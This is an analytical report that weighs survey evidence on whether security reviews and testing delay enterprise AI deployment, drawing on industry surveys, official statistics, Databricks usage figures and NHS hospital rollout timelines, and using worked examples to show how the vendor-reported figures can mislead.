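But Michael Isensee, a partner at the consultancy KPMG, warns that security chiefs whom colleagues see as an obstacle lose influence, and that projects then go ahead without them. Deloitte's 2026 survey of 662 senior technology leaders found that many security chiefs are now measured partly on how well they build security into AI initiatives and on the business value they make possible. Both firms advise companies on security and would like security chiefs to see themselves as partners of the business. Pressure from senior management can also favour approval. Trend Micro's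 *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), based on a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, describes companies that deploy AI despite known security and compliance risks. Trend Micro sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in reports of reckless deployment, just as Protegrity has in reports of delay.

In most of the organisations EMA surveyed, someone other than the security chief approves deployments. The chief information officer or chief technology officer does so in 35.5% of them, and the head of AI in 7.2%. These people usually have to deliver new systems as well as protect them, so their incentives should be more balanced. If the security chief's incentives cause long delays, organisations where the security chief decides should report longer delays than the rest. EMA collected the answers needed for this comparison but did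 not publish it.

### The surveys by Apono, NetFoundry and Ponemon

Three other surveys from the past year seem to confirm EMA's result, though all four asked about quite different things. *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI* (Avner, 2026) presents Apono's survey of 250 senior security professionals. *Every CISO feels the pressure to secure AI. Almost none feel ready* (NetFoundry, 2026) reports that network changes for AI take eight days on average. *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (Ponemon Institute, 2026) has the largest sample of the four, with 1,878 IT and security practitioners.

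| Survey | Sponsor and what it sells | Who answered | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA (Steffen) | Protegrity, data protection | 152 IT and security leaders, April 2026 | 82.9% agree that security or compliance reviews have delayed AI projects |
| Apono (Avner) | Apono, access control | 250 senior security professionals in firms with 250 or more staff, December 2025 | 98% say security and data concerns slowed projects, added review steps or reduced scope |
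| NetFoundry | NetFoundry, secure network connections | 200 security and technology chiefs in US firms with 1,000 or more staff, May and June 2026 | 8 days on average from request to implementation of a network change |
| Ponemon Institute | OpenText, information management and security software | 1,878 IT and security practitioners worldwide, November 2025 | 43% of those with no plans to adopt agents blame a lack of risk and security controls |

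Apono's 98% combines delays with added scrutiny and reduced scope, which don't necessarily delay a launch. A company that added a single form to its approval process would count towards the 98% even if every project launched on time. Most respondents (77%) reported "moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny". Only 21% reported the more serious effects, significant delays or reduced scope, and some of them may have launched a smaller project on schedule. Apono also asked about security and data "concerns" rather than security review, and concerns might lead a team to change its plans long before any reviewer sees them.

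The same difficulty applies to an Okta survey in which 69% of 150 decision-makers said that security concerns were slowing the adoption of agents. Okta's figure is much lower than Apono's 98%, perhaps because adding a review step was not enough to be counted in Okta's survey.

NetFoundry comes closest to measuring time, but its figures cover a single network change, such as a new firewall rule that lets an agent reach a database. Of the 200 leaders, 51% said such changes caused a delay of one to two weeks. Risk and compliance approvals were a leading cause for 55%, and the same share blamed the need to coordinate several teams. At eight days per change, a project that needs three changes might wait eight days if the requests go in together, or 24 if each has to follow the last.

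NetFoundry describes the eight days as time "added", but they run from the request to the finished change. Some of that time would be needed even if nobody checked anything, because an engineer still has to make the change. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* attributes the waits to security leaders' lack of confidence in their tools, and recommends the company's own product, which works without firewall changes. A NetFoundry employee who wrote about the results in Global Nerdy's *Security leaders we surveyed feel pressure to secure their AI* told readers they were right to "raise an eyebrow" at a survey his employer had commissioned.

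Readers are most likely to misread Ponemon's 43%. Only the 19% of respondents whose organisations had no plans to adopt agents answered the question, so the 43% amounts to about 8% of the whole sample. Each of them picked two reasons from a list of six, so random choices would have given each reason about 33%. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* nevertheless put the figure under a heading about risk concerns "delaying deployment" and reported that nearly half of respondents lacked proper controls for agents.

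Ponemon asked why organisations would not adopt agents at all, and these respondents said they had too few controls. That fits the case for testing at least as well as the case against it, since an organisation that lacks controls might adopt agents once it has them. Ponemon also used answers from only 3.3% of the 56,779 people it invited, and it warns that those who did not reply may hold different views.

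EMA's is therefore the only one of the four surveys that asked directly whether reviews delay AI projects and for how long.

### How far EMA's figures can be trusted

EMA's main question has two faults that survey researchers warn against. It asked IT leaders to agree or disagree with a statement, and Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against this because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. That tendency is strongest among less educated and less informed people, so it may not have inflated the IT leaders' answers by much. But the wording also gave them only one effect to consider. Pew recommends a choice between alternatives, so EMA could have asked whether reviews had delayed projects, speeded them up or made little difference.

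The statement also combines two kinds of review in the phrase "data security or compliance reviews". Pew calls such questions double-barrelled and says the answers are hard to interpret. A respondent whose project had waited only for a legal contract should have agreed with EMA's statement. The 55.3% of respondents who picked security reviews as a bottleneck are better evidence, because that list had a separate option for audit and compliance. The security option has its own slant, however, since EMA worded it as "Security reviews stalling the move from prototype to production".

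A more serious fault is that EMA counted organisations but often draws conclusions about projects, which it did not count. Steffen writes that AI projects face a "66.7% probability" of delays of a month or more. Protegrity's press release says that more than two thirds of delayed "initiatives" were stalled for at least a month. In fact, 84 of the 126 organisations, exactly two thirds, reported a delay of that length.

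The share of organisations that have had a delay can be much larger than the share of projects delayed. Suppose that each AI project has a 10% chance of a delay from review, independently of the others. A company with 17 projects then has an 83% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁷) of at least one delay. If every organisation in the survey were like this, about 83% could truthfully agree with EMA's statement, close to the 82.9% that did, even though 90% of projects had no delay. The true share of delayed projects may be much higher than 10%, but the survey result doesn't show whether it is.

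The reported delay lengths have the same weakness. EMA asked "How long were your AI projects delayed", and a respondent with several projects had to decide whether to give the typical delay or the worst. People remember bad delays better, so the two-month median may overstate the delay to an ordinary project.

There is also no estimate of how long the same projects would have taken without a review. A retailer that planned for ten weeks of review and took ten might report no delay, while one that planned for none and took three weeks would report a delay. Reviews also overlap with other work. If the refund tool will not be ready until week 12 and the reviewers finish in week 10, the review has not delayed deployment. When reviewers find a serious flaw, the weeks developers spend repairing it may look like a review delay, although a careful team would have had to repair it anyway.

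A better study would follow individual projects and record when each was otherwise ready to launch, when reviewers approved it, and how much of the time in between was spent on repairs. Without such records, there is little evidence for Steffen's conclusion that friction costs companies more than computing power or talent. He multiplies the median delay across all of a company's projects, but EMA published no figures on the cost of delays, computing or staff.

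EMA's own results also suggest that reviews seldom stop AI work. Only 1.3% of respondents, or two organisations, said their AI initiatives were currently paused because of risk or compliance concerns, while 37.5% were extending AI across several departments and 20.4% were already deploying autonomous agents. About 88% planned to raise their budgets for agents by at least 10% over the following year, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected reviewers to block most of the resulting work.

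Steffen accepts this and says that companies are adopting AI, but later and in a weaker form than they intended. But the 1.3% figure is limited too, because respondents could choose only one stage for the whole organisation. A company that abandoned five of its 30 AI projects after long reviews would still have described itself as expanding its use of AI, and the survey would not have recorded the five abandoned projects.

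## Whether security is what holds most organisations back

Defenders and critics of security testing both assume that security is one of the main things slowing AI adoption. If they are wrong, their dispute matters less, because a firm that sees no use for AI, or has nobody who could set it up, will not adopt it sooner just because its security review is better or shorter.

Technology companies and consultancies usually find in their business surveys that security is at or near the top of the obstacles to adopting AI, but government statisticians usually find it lower down, behind a lack of skills or a lack of need. Both can be right, because they ask different firms different questions.

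### Industry surveys

Docker, which sells tools for building software and running it in isolation, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision makers about AI agents. Security was the top blocker to building agents for 40% of respondents. Yet 60% of the organisations already had agents in production, a third of them at an early stage. Security may have slowed these organisations or limited what they launched, but it had not stopped most of them from launching agents.

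Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring other software, surveyed 919 senior leaders who work on agents at companies with revenues of at least $100 million. *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots* (Williams, 2026) reports that 52% cited "security, privacy or compliance" as a barrier, 51% cited the technical difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale, and 44% cited a shortage of skilled staff or training. In a sample of that size, security's one-point lead over technical difficulty is too small to mean anything. The headline also combines two separate findings, that about half of the agent projects were still prototypes or pilots and that about half of the leaders cited security. Nothing shows that the stalled projects belonged to the leaders who cited security, and some of the pilots may have been new rather than stalled.

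The largest figure comes from KPMG's quarterly survey of senior leaders, in which 91% put "data security, privacy, and risk concerns" at the top of the influences on their AI strategy for the next six months, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An influence on strategy is not necessarily an obstacle, since a company that raised its security budget in order to launch more agents would also be in the 91%. More than half of the organisations surveyed were deploying agents, and another 30% were testing them.

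### Official surveys

In December 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which sells no security products, surveyed about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries on AI. It asked all but the 7% of firms that already made significant use of AI why they did not use it, or did not use it more. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed the answers in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*.

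Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, runs a much larger survey. About 157,000 firms with at least ten staff took part in 2025, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026). Firms that had considered AI but did not use it gave their reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), takes the results from Eurostat's database.

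The US Census Bureau added questions on AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the reasons for limited adoption in that state, where results closely track the national ones. Statistics Canada asked a similar question in the summer of 2025, and *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2025) reports the answers from a sample of 9,494 businesses. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) draws on telephone interviews in early 2025 with 3,500 British firms that had at least five staff.

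| Survey | Firms that gave reasons | Most common reason | Closest option to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB (Ferrando and colleagues) | non-users, and users below "significant" | lack of AI skills, 25% | data, privacy and ethical concerns, 19% |
| Eurostat (AI Council at BCCI) | non-users that had considered AI | lack of expertise, 70.3% | data protection and privacy, 52.7% |
| US Census Bureau, North Carolina (Smith) | no plans to use AI within six months | not applicable, 63% | privacy or security, about 22% |
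| Statistics Canada (Bryan and colleagues) | no plans to use AI within a year | not relevant, 78.1% | privacy or security, 8.1% |
| DSIT | all firms | no use identified, 71% | none |

In June 2026, Britain's statistics office, the ONS, asked firms whether anything had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Among firms with ten or more staff, 41% reported no barrier. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, reaching about 18% in firms with 100 to 249 staff. Cost was a barrier for between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size.

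Official surveys also have weaknesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of only about 10% for the American AI questions. The roughly 117,000 businesses that answered are enough to keep random error small, but the results could still be biased if the firms that ignored the survey differ from them. Statisticians can correct for differences in size and industry, but not easily for an owner's attitude to technology. The bias may be modest, because the survey mostly covers topics such as revenue and staffing, so few firms would have refused because of the AI questions.

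The Eurostat figures also leave out financial firms, and the ONS figures leave out finance, insurance and public administration. Banks and government departments hold a lot of sensitive data, so these surveys miss some of the organisations most likely to worry about security.

### What happens when the base changes

Only a small group of firms answered the question behind Eurostat's 52.7% figure, so it does not show that more than half of European firms hold back from AI over privacy.

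Among 1,000 EU firms that match Eurostat's averages, about 200 use AI, about 110 have considered it but do not use it, and about 690 have never considered it. Only the 110 give reasons for not using it. About 78 of them say they lack expertise, 59 are unsure of the legal consequences and 58 fear breaching data protection or privacy rules. Those 58 are 52.7% of the firms that have considered AI but do not use it, but only 5.8% of all firms.

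The share is somewhat higher in bigger companies. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* gives 7.95% for firms with 50 to 249 staff and 9.31% for larger ones. These are evidently percentages of all firms of each size, because the same set of figures shows 10.32% of large firms citing a lack of expertise, compared with 65.1% of the large firms that had considered AI.

A firm can also have several reasons for not adopting AI, so removing one may not change its decision. Of the firms that had considered AI, 70.3% said they lacked expertise, so at most 29.7%, or 33 of the original 1,000 firms, cited privacy without also citing expertise. If every reason a firm gives is enough to stop it, resolving all privacy concerns would let no more than these 33 adopt AI, and fewer once legal doubts and costs are counted.

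This calculation understates the role of security a little. Some firms that say they lack expertise may mean that nobody on the staff can judge whether an AI system is safe, and an outside test might make up for that. Eurostat also does not put its question to the 200 firms that already use AI. Some of them may be keeping agents away from customer data for security reasons, which the results would not show.

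The American figures also depend on which firms are counted. North Carolina's 22% covers only firms with no plans to use AI, which make up 56.4% of the state's businesses according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. About 12% of all businesses there therefore cited privacy or security. But 63% of the firms without plans said AI did not apply to them, which no security review could change. Among the other 37%, at most about 60% cited privacy or security (22 out of 37). The true share is probably lower, because firms could pick more than one reason, and some of those that said AI did not apply may have cited privacy or security too. Even so, privacy and security came up about three times as often as cost, at 7%, or a lack of skilled workers, at 6%. Security and privacy may well be a leading objection among American firms that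 can see a use for AI.

### Who answers, and at what stage

Docker surveyed people who build software or make decisions about it, and Dynatrace surveyed leaders already working on agents. Respondents would not have been in these samples unless they had found a use for AI and had at least some of the staff to pursue it. The samples therefore mostly excluded organisations facing the two most common obstacles in the official surveys.

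DSIT found that 81% of firms with no plans for AI had not identified a use for it, while only 30% of firms already using AI said this had hindered wider use. Skills were a more persistent obstacle, named by 59% of firms without plans and 54% of users. Because the lack of a use case matters less as firms advance, it makes sense for an industry survey to leave it out when asking about established projects, but a shortage of skills seems to remain a problem at both stages.

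People also notice the obstacles in their own job. A security chief sees every project that fails a security check but may never hear of one that the sales department dropped because it had no budget. This applies to the EMA survey of IT and security leaders, and perhaps less to the developers Docker surveyed, who also deal with broken integrations. The person answering an official survey for a small firm may instead miss security problems, because they have never looked closely enough at an AI system to find them.

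Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely depending on who is asked and how researchers count. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared a Census Bureau estimate of 18% with one of 78% from a survey of business executives. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, so a bakery with five staff counts as much as a bank with 50,000. The executive survey weights firms by employment, so its figure is roughly the share of workers whose firm has adopted AI. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, so the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as who answered and what counted as using AI.

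The choice between counting firms and counting workers also affects how important security looks. If large firms worry about it more than small ones do, it will look minor in a count of firms and more important in a count of workers.

### The options on the form

Survey respondents mostly choose from the answers listed, and neither Eurostat nor DSIT listed security as a reason for not adopting AI. A British firm that feared prompt injection would have had to choose "ethical concerns" or volunteer its own answer. When DSIT asked AI users what had hindered wider adoption, 24% chose ethical concerns from the list, while 2% mentioned confidentiality or data protection, apparently unprompted. The 2% figure reflects the questionnaire's design more than British firms' concerns, so it is weak evidence against the claim that security holds back adoption.

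Industry surveys tend to have the opposite problem, because they combine several worries in one option. Eurostat's figures show how much this can matter. Lack of expertise comes first at 70.3%, followed by legal doubt at 53.6% and privacy at 52.7%. If Eurostat had offered "privacy or legal concerns" as a single option, between 53.6% and 100% of firms would have chosen it, depending on how many had both worries. It would have overtaken expertise unless more than about 36% of firms had both. Dynatrace's "security, privacy or compliance" option combines three worries, while skills are a separate option.

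The number of answers each survey allowed also affects its percentages. The ECB's shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each firm gave one main reason, while Eurostat's add up to well over 200%, so firms could give several. This would explain why skills, the top reason in both surveys, accounts for 25% in the ECB's and 70.3% in Eurostat's. It would also make the ECB's 19% for data, privacy and ethical concerns more significant than it looks, because those firms chose these concerns over every other reason.

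The American and European results differ even more on skills. Only 6% of the North Carolina firms without plans said they lacked skilled workers. But the Census Bureau lists a lack of knowledge about AI separately, at about 22%, and many of those firms would presumably have ticked Eurostat's "lack of relevant expertise".

### Security, privacy and legal doubt

None of the official surveys measures security separately. The closest answer options include privacy, data protection or ethics, and a security test can settle only some of these concerns.

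A firm that chose Eurostat's privacy option might have feared a leak, which a tester can look for. It might equally have been unsure whether the law allowed it to share customers' data with an AI supplier, and security testing cannot resolve that.

Testers can do even less to resolve legal doubt. The EU's AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council did not adopt a delay to its rules for high-risk systems until June, according to AI Council at BCCI. A firm planning a high-risk system that spring could not be sure which rules would apply in the autumn. An architecture practice raised a different kind of doubt with DSIT's interviewers. It wanted to know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. Testing might make such a mistake less likely, but it would not settle who was liable.

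Canada's results suggest that legal obstacles are not important everywhere. Only 2.2% of Canadian firms without plans for AI said that laws or regulations prevented or restricted its use, about a quarter of the share that cited privacy or security. But the Canadian survey option is narrower than Eurostat's, because it leaves out firms that are unsure about the law but do not believe it forbids anything.

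Ethical concerns often have nothing to do with attackers. In DSIT's interviews, they included job losses and bias in hiring. Firms worried about these would have counted towards the ECB's 19%, so the share concerned about security must be lower, by an unknown amount.

Firms can also worry about security and deploy AI anyway. In 100 follow-up interviews for DSIT, firms named data security and the accuracy of results as the most common challenges in deploying AI safely, but most said their concerns about trust had neither prevented nor delayed deployment. This is more direct evidence than a list of barriers because it concerns what firms did. However, it dates from spring 2025, when 85% of British firms using AI used it to process or generate text and 7% used agents. Many used a chatbot to draft marketing copy, which a member of staff read before it was used.

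### Where security is likely to be the limit

The ECB's results by firm size are the best official evidence on which firms security affects most.

| Reason for not using AI, or not using it more | Firms with under 250 staff | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 24% | 26% |
| Data, privacy and ethical concerns | 16% | 23% |
| Incompatible software or hardware | 17% | 23% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 20% | 8% |

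Large firms are less likely to say AI is not useful and more likely to worry about data, privacy and ethics. Firms in information technology and research, which know AI well, show the same pattern, with 26% citing these concerns and only 11% saying AI was not useful. In Eurostat's data, large firms also cited privacy almost as often as a lack of expertise (9.31% and 10.32%), whereas firms overall cited it clearly less often.

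Knowing AI well does not always make firms cautious. Ferrando and colleagues found that only 9% of firms backed by venture capital cited data, privacy and ethical concerns, while 39% lacked skills. These firms may have less data to lose, or investors who push them to launch quickly. A firm's sector and size are therefore only a rough guide to whether security will hold it back.

The type of AI probably matters as much as the type of firm. In DSIT's survey, 32% of firms using or planning to use agents reported significant barriers to implementing them, compared with 18% for text tools. Only 194 firms answered about agents, and the question covered barriers of every kind, so some of the difference must come from cost or complexity. But the difference is consistent with security mattering more for systems that can act.

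Security is therefore most likely to be the limiting factor in a large organisation that has found a use for an agent, has the staff to build it, and wants to give it access to money or sensitive data. It is unlikely to be stopping a small building firm from using AI, since 88% of British construction firms neither use AI nor plan to, and firms in that sector are more likely than average to think it irrelevant. Organisations of the first kind are a minority of firms but employ a much larger share of the workforce, and many banks and public bodies that the official surveys leave out are probably among them.

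Even in those organisations, security is rarely the only obstacle. In the ECB's survey, large firms cited incompatible systems as often as data, privacy and ethical concerns, and cited a lack of skills slightly more often. A retailer whose orders sit in a 20-year-old database could halve its security review time and still wait months for someone to connect an AI agent to that database.

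## Whether organisations that test deploy more because they test

Companies that use tools to govern or evaluate their AI seem to put many more AI projects into production than other companies. The best-known figures come from *State of AI Agents*, a January 2026 report by Databricks, whose platform other companies use to store data and build AI systems. It found that companies using governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production, and those using evaluation tools nearly six times more.

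Databricks took these figures from records of how more than 20,000 customers used its platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. Unlike the surveys of review delays, they do not depend on anyone's memory or opinion. But Databricks, which sells governance and evaluation tools, also draws a conclusion about cause. It calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale and describes both kinds of tool as "key drivers" of getting AI into production.

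### What the figures count

Databricks does not define a project, so a chatbot for ten employees may count as much as an agent that handles a bank's loan applications. It also does not adjust for company size, although its customers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies. It can count only activity on its own platform. A company that stores its data with Databricks but builds its agents elsewhere would presumably appear as a customer with no governance tool and no projects, which would raise the ratio.

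The comparison group is unclear too. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) says that companies with governance tools deploy 12 times more projects than "the average firm", but for evaluation tools it compares users with non-users. If "the average firm" means the average of all customers, at most one customer in twelve can be using governance tools, because a larger share would have more projects than all customers combined.

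Neither figure is specifically about security. Databricks' governance product controls how companies use data and models, for instance by limiting requests, and a company can use it without attacking its own agent. The evaluation tools mostly measure quality. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* describes ready-made tests in which a language model scores an agent's answers for relevance, safety, correctness and groundedness (whether the source material supports the answer). Customers can also write their own tests, and some may well include prompt injection, but the sixfold figure covers all users of the tools, whatever their purpose.

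Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people from organisations with at least 250 staff in May and June 2025. Organisations that regularly assessed the performance and compliance of their AI systems were over three times as likely to report high value from generative AI. This result doesn't measure how many AI systems they deployed or how quickly. Gartner's analyst Kjell Carlsson cautioned that the benefit depends on the practice and that some practices "just help reduce risk and support legal compliance".

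Critics of testing can also cite the same survey, in which organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk, trusted users were 3.3 times as likely to report high value. Gartner counts this expansion as good governance, provided that the organisation does it safely, but the value could equally come from lifting restrictions. Or the value may have come first, since companies tend to give more people a tool that has already proved useful.

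The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports on a survey of 300 IT and security professionals conducted that summer. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early adoption of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance, a non-profit, analysed the answers.

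An organisation can have a comprehensive policy without testing anything. The Alliance also found that 70% of organisations with comprehensive policies had "tested AI capabilities for security", which means that their security teams had tried using AI in their own work, such as detecting intruders. It does not mean that anyone had tested the security of an AI system.

### A ratio of nine from a tool that does nothing

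A large ratio can arise even if a tool has no effect. In a hypothetical market, 100 large firms each have 60 AI projects in production and 900 small firms each have three. A supplier sells a governance tool that does nothing, and 80% of the large firms and 5% of the small ones buy it.

| | Firms | Projects | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large buyers | 80 | 4,800 | 60 |
| Small buyers | 45 | 135 | 3 |
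| All buyers | 125 | 4,935 | 39.5 |
| Large non-buyers | 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Small non-buyers | 855 | 2,565 | 3 |
| All non-buyers | 875 | 3,765 | 4.3 |

Firms that bought the useless tool have about nine times as many projects as firms that didn't, but only because 64% of buyers are large, compared with about 2% of non-buyers. Among firms of the same size, buyers and non-buyers have exactly the same number of projects. If 95% of the large firms bought the tool, buyers would have 12.5 times as many projects as non-buyers.

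The choice of comparison group also changes the result. The average across all 1,000 firms is 8.7 projects, so the supplier could truthfully advertise that its customers have either nine times as many projects as other firms or 4.5 times as many as the average firm.

Databricks' tools may still have an effect. If the tool in the example raised every buyer's output by 30%, the ratio would be about 12, the same as Databricks reports. A 30% gain would be valuable, but a customer who read the ratio as the tool's effect would expect a gain of 1,100%. Databricks could remove most of this problem by comparing customers of similar size, which its own records should allow. Its newer AI Index, updated in November 2026, covers which models companies use and what they spend on them, but not how many projects reach production.

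### Size, timing and competence

The example works only if large organisations both run more AI projects and are more likely to buy governance tools. Databricks does not publish a breakdown by size, but American hospitals seem to follow a similar pattern. ONC, the US government's health technology office, reports that small, rural and independent hospitals lagged in adopting predictive AI. They also seem less able to govern it. Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research firm, reports that 34% of large medical centres but 15% of small hospitals were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days.

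Testing may also follow adoption rather than drive it. Craig Wiley, who leads AI products at Databricks, told SiliconANGLE that governance is "a trailing behavior" that usually follows adoption. He said companies start to worry about it once they have built enough for it to become "nerve-wracking".

If every company bought a governance tool when it launched its 20th project, every buyer would have at least 20 projects and every non-buyer fewer. The tool would appear to increase deployment greatly even if it did nothing. At least for the first projects, Wiley's description does not fit well with his employer's claim that governance is a precondition.

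Defenders can reasonably reply that a nervous company might have stopped at 20 projects without the tool, so governance would have made the next 20 possible. This would fit the earlier argument that testing gives an approver grounds to say yes. To check this explanation, Databricks would have to compare each company's launches before and after buying the tool with those of similar companies that had not yet bought it. Databricks should have plenty of cases to study, because the number of customers using its governance product grew sevenfold between January and October 2025.

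General competence is harder to rule out than size, because well-run companies are more likely both to test their agents and to finish them. Black Book's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI* reports that hospital AI programmes with dashboards, clear ownership and structured reporting reached an early financial return in about 7.5 months, compared with 13.5 months for less structured ones. Clear ownership would probably help a project even without security testing.

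Another weakness of the surveys by Gartner and the Cloud Security Alliance is that the same person described both the organisation's governance and its success with AI. Someone who is proud of their company's AI programme may rate both highly. Databricks' usage records avoid this problem.

### Comparing like with like

A company could learn much more by introducing security testing at different times in different divisions. Suppose a retail group has ten divisions and starts testing in five of them in January and in the other five in July. Between January and June, launches in the first five rise to 35, from 20 in the previous six months. Launches in the other five also rise, from 20 to 30, perhaps because the models have improved. The better estimate of testing's effect is therefore five extra launches, rather than the 15 found by comparing the first five divisions before and after testing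 began.

This method assumes that deployment would have grown equally in both groups without testing. The organisation should randomise the order in which divisions start testing, because if keen divisions volunteer to go first, their competence could again explain any difference in deployment. It should count withdrawals as well as launches.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses a related method to follow software developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. It compares each developer with their own earlier record, which controls for stable differences in skill. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.5 times the earlier level as use increased. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the study could not establish the exact size of the effect. A study of security testing in which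 teams chose whether to be tested would have the same limitation.

Leaving out a comparison group altogether is a bigger problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes three software projects that began to require written specifications for code produced with AI. The median time to deliver a feature fell from 8–12 working days to 6–9, and urgent late fixes fell from 3–5 per work cycle to 1–2. The AI models also improved during the study, and without a parallel group it is unclear how much of the gain came from governance rather than better models. The new process also had more to do with planning than with security.

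Many companies could support another kind of study with data they already have, the tickets that teams file to request a security review. A researcher could compare projects that waited for different lengths of time or received different amounts of testing. The projects have to be similar, because a change in the mix can reverse the result. Suppose that in one year a company reviews ten simple chatbots, which wait one week each, and ten payment agents, which wait ten weeks each. The average wait is 5.5 weeks. The next year it reviews 18 chatbots, which wait 1.5 weeks each, and two payment agents, which wait 12 weeks each. The average falls to about 2.6 weeks, although both kinds of project now wait longer.

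*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found a real case of this in the public database of software security flaws run by GitHub, a code-sharing site. Entries with signs of AI involvement had a shorter average wait for review than older entries, mainly because more of them arrived by a faster route. Within each route, their median wait was longer. Waits had also grown generally, and the median for other entries on the faster route rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. A company that introduced a new testing process during such a rise could easily blame the process for delays that would have happened anyway.

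Some companies have a rule that could serve as an experiment, such as requiring a full security test only for agents that can spend more than £1,000. Agents with limits of £950 and £1,050 are probably much alike, so a difference in how long they take to launch would be good evidence of how much the test delays a launch. But teams that know the rule may set their limit at £999 to avoid the test. That would spoil the comparison, though it would be useful to know that teams were avoiding the test.

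No published study appears to have used any of these methods to measure how security testing affects AI deployment. One reason may be that organisations do not keep the necessary records. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), an interview study, two people from health and finance said they wanted to try to count the mistakes their reviews caught.

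### How long hospitals take to approve AI

Hospitals have published better records of review times than most companies. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) followed five hospitals in England and Wales that were installing the same product, which looks for spinal fractures on CT scans taken for other reasons. Differences in the product therefore cannot explain why some hospitals took longer than others.

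| Hospital | Forms required | Months to data protection sign-off | Further months to first scan | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| D | 4 | 13 | withdrew | none |
| E | 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Hospital A signed its contract only when its paperwork was ready, so its figures count from April 2022, when the other four signed.

The amount of paperwork does not explain the waits. Hospital B required the most forms and approved the tool fastest, while hospital A required only one and took 13 months. Each hospital had a single contact for data protection questions, often with nobody to cover during holidays or illness.

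Quick approval also saved the hospitals little time. Hospital B signed off eight months before hospital A but analysed its first scan only three months earlier, because installation took longer. The outside supplier that ran hospital B's radiology systems would not proceed until it had received £20,000. At hospital E, the IT department took six months to respond to the first set-up request. In such places, a faster review might have left an approved product waiting for installation. But one hospital would not start any IT work until the review was over, so its review probably did delay the launch.

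Hospital D is the clearest case of lost adoption. Its reviewers spent 12 months examining how the project combined research with patient care, then raised new concerns about indemnity and procurement that no other hospital had raised. The hospital and the project team agreed that the hospital should withdraw. It was the only one of the five whose lead clinician had experience of introducing AI.

These reviews were mostly about data protection and clinical safety. They included some security questions, such as firewall access and the risks of cloud computing, but Vijjhalwar and colleagues do not describe anyone testing the tool by attacking it. They worked out the times afterwards from emails and other project records, and two of them work for Nanox AI, which makes the tool. A tool that reads scans also has far fewer ways to do harm than an agent that can send messages or change records.

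A larger NHS programme also ran late. In 2023, NHS England gave 66 hospital trusts £21 million to introduce AI for chest scans, and expected the first to start using it that December. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) found that the first sites started in May 2024. The tools were in use at 24 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 of the 66 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

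Review was one of several causes of the delays. Some governance committees met so rarely that projects waited for the next meeting. Trusts often accepted only their own forms, even though every supplier had already met national requirements on data protection and cyber security. But in the three networks of trusts that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, contracts alone were four to ten months late. Losing bidders had challenged decisions, staff were busy with winter patients, and many trusts had to connect the AI to different computer systems.

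Like the divisions of the retail group, the 66 trusts started at different times, but nobody assigned their start dates. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found it easier to get through the approvals, and those trusts might well have done better with AI anyway. Comparing early and late starters would therefore mix the effect of review with the effect of good management.

American reports give a similarly wide range of times. In the algorithm review board interviews, one person from the health sector said full approval of a system connected to patient records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes a health system that aims to go from idea to decision in 30 days, though this is a target, not a measured time. Staffing may explain part of the range. Elion's *New Report Finds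 Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* says over 75% of health systems run AI governance with at most two dedicated full-time staff. Elion helps hospitals vet new technology, so it has a commercial interest in their feeling overwhelmed.

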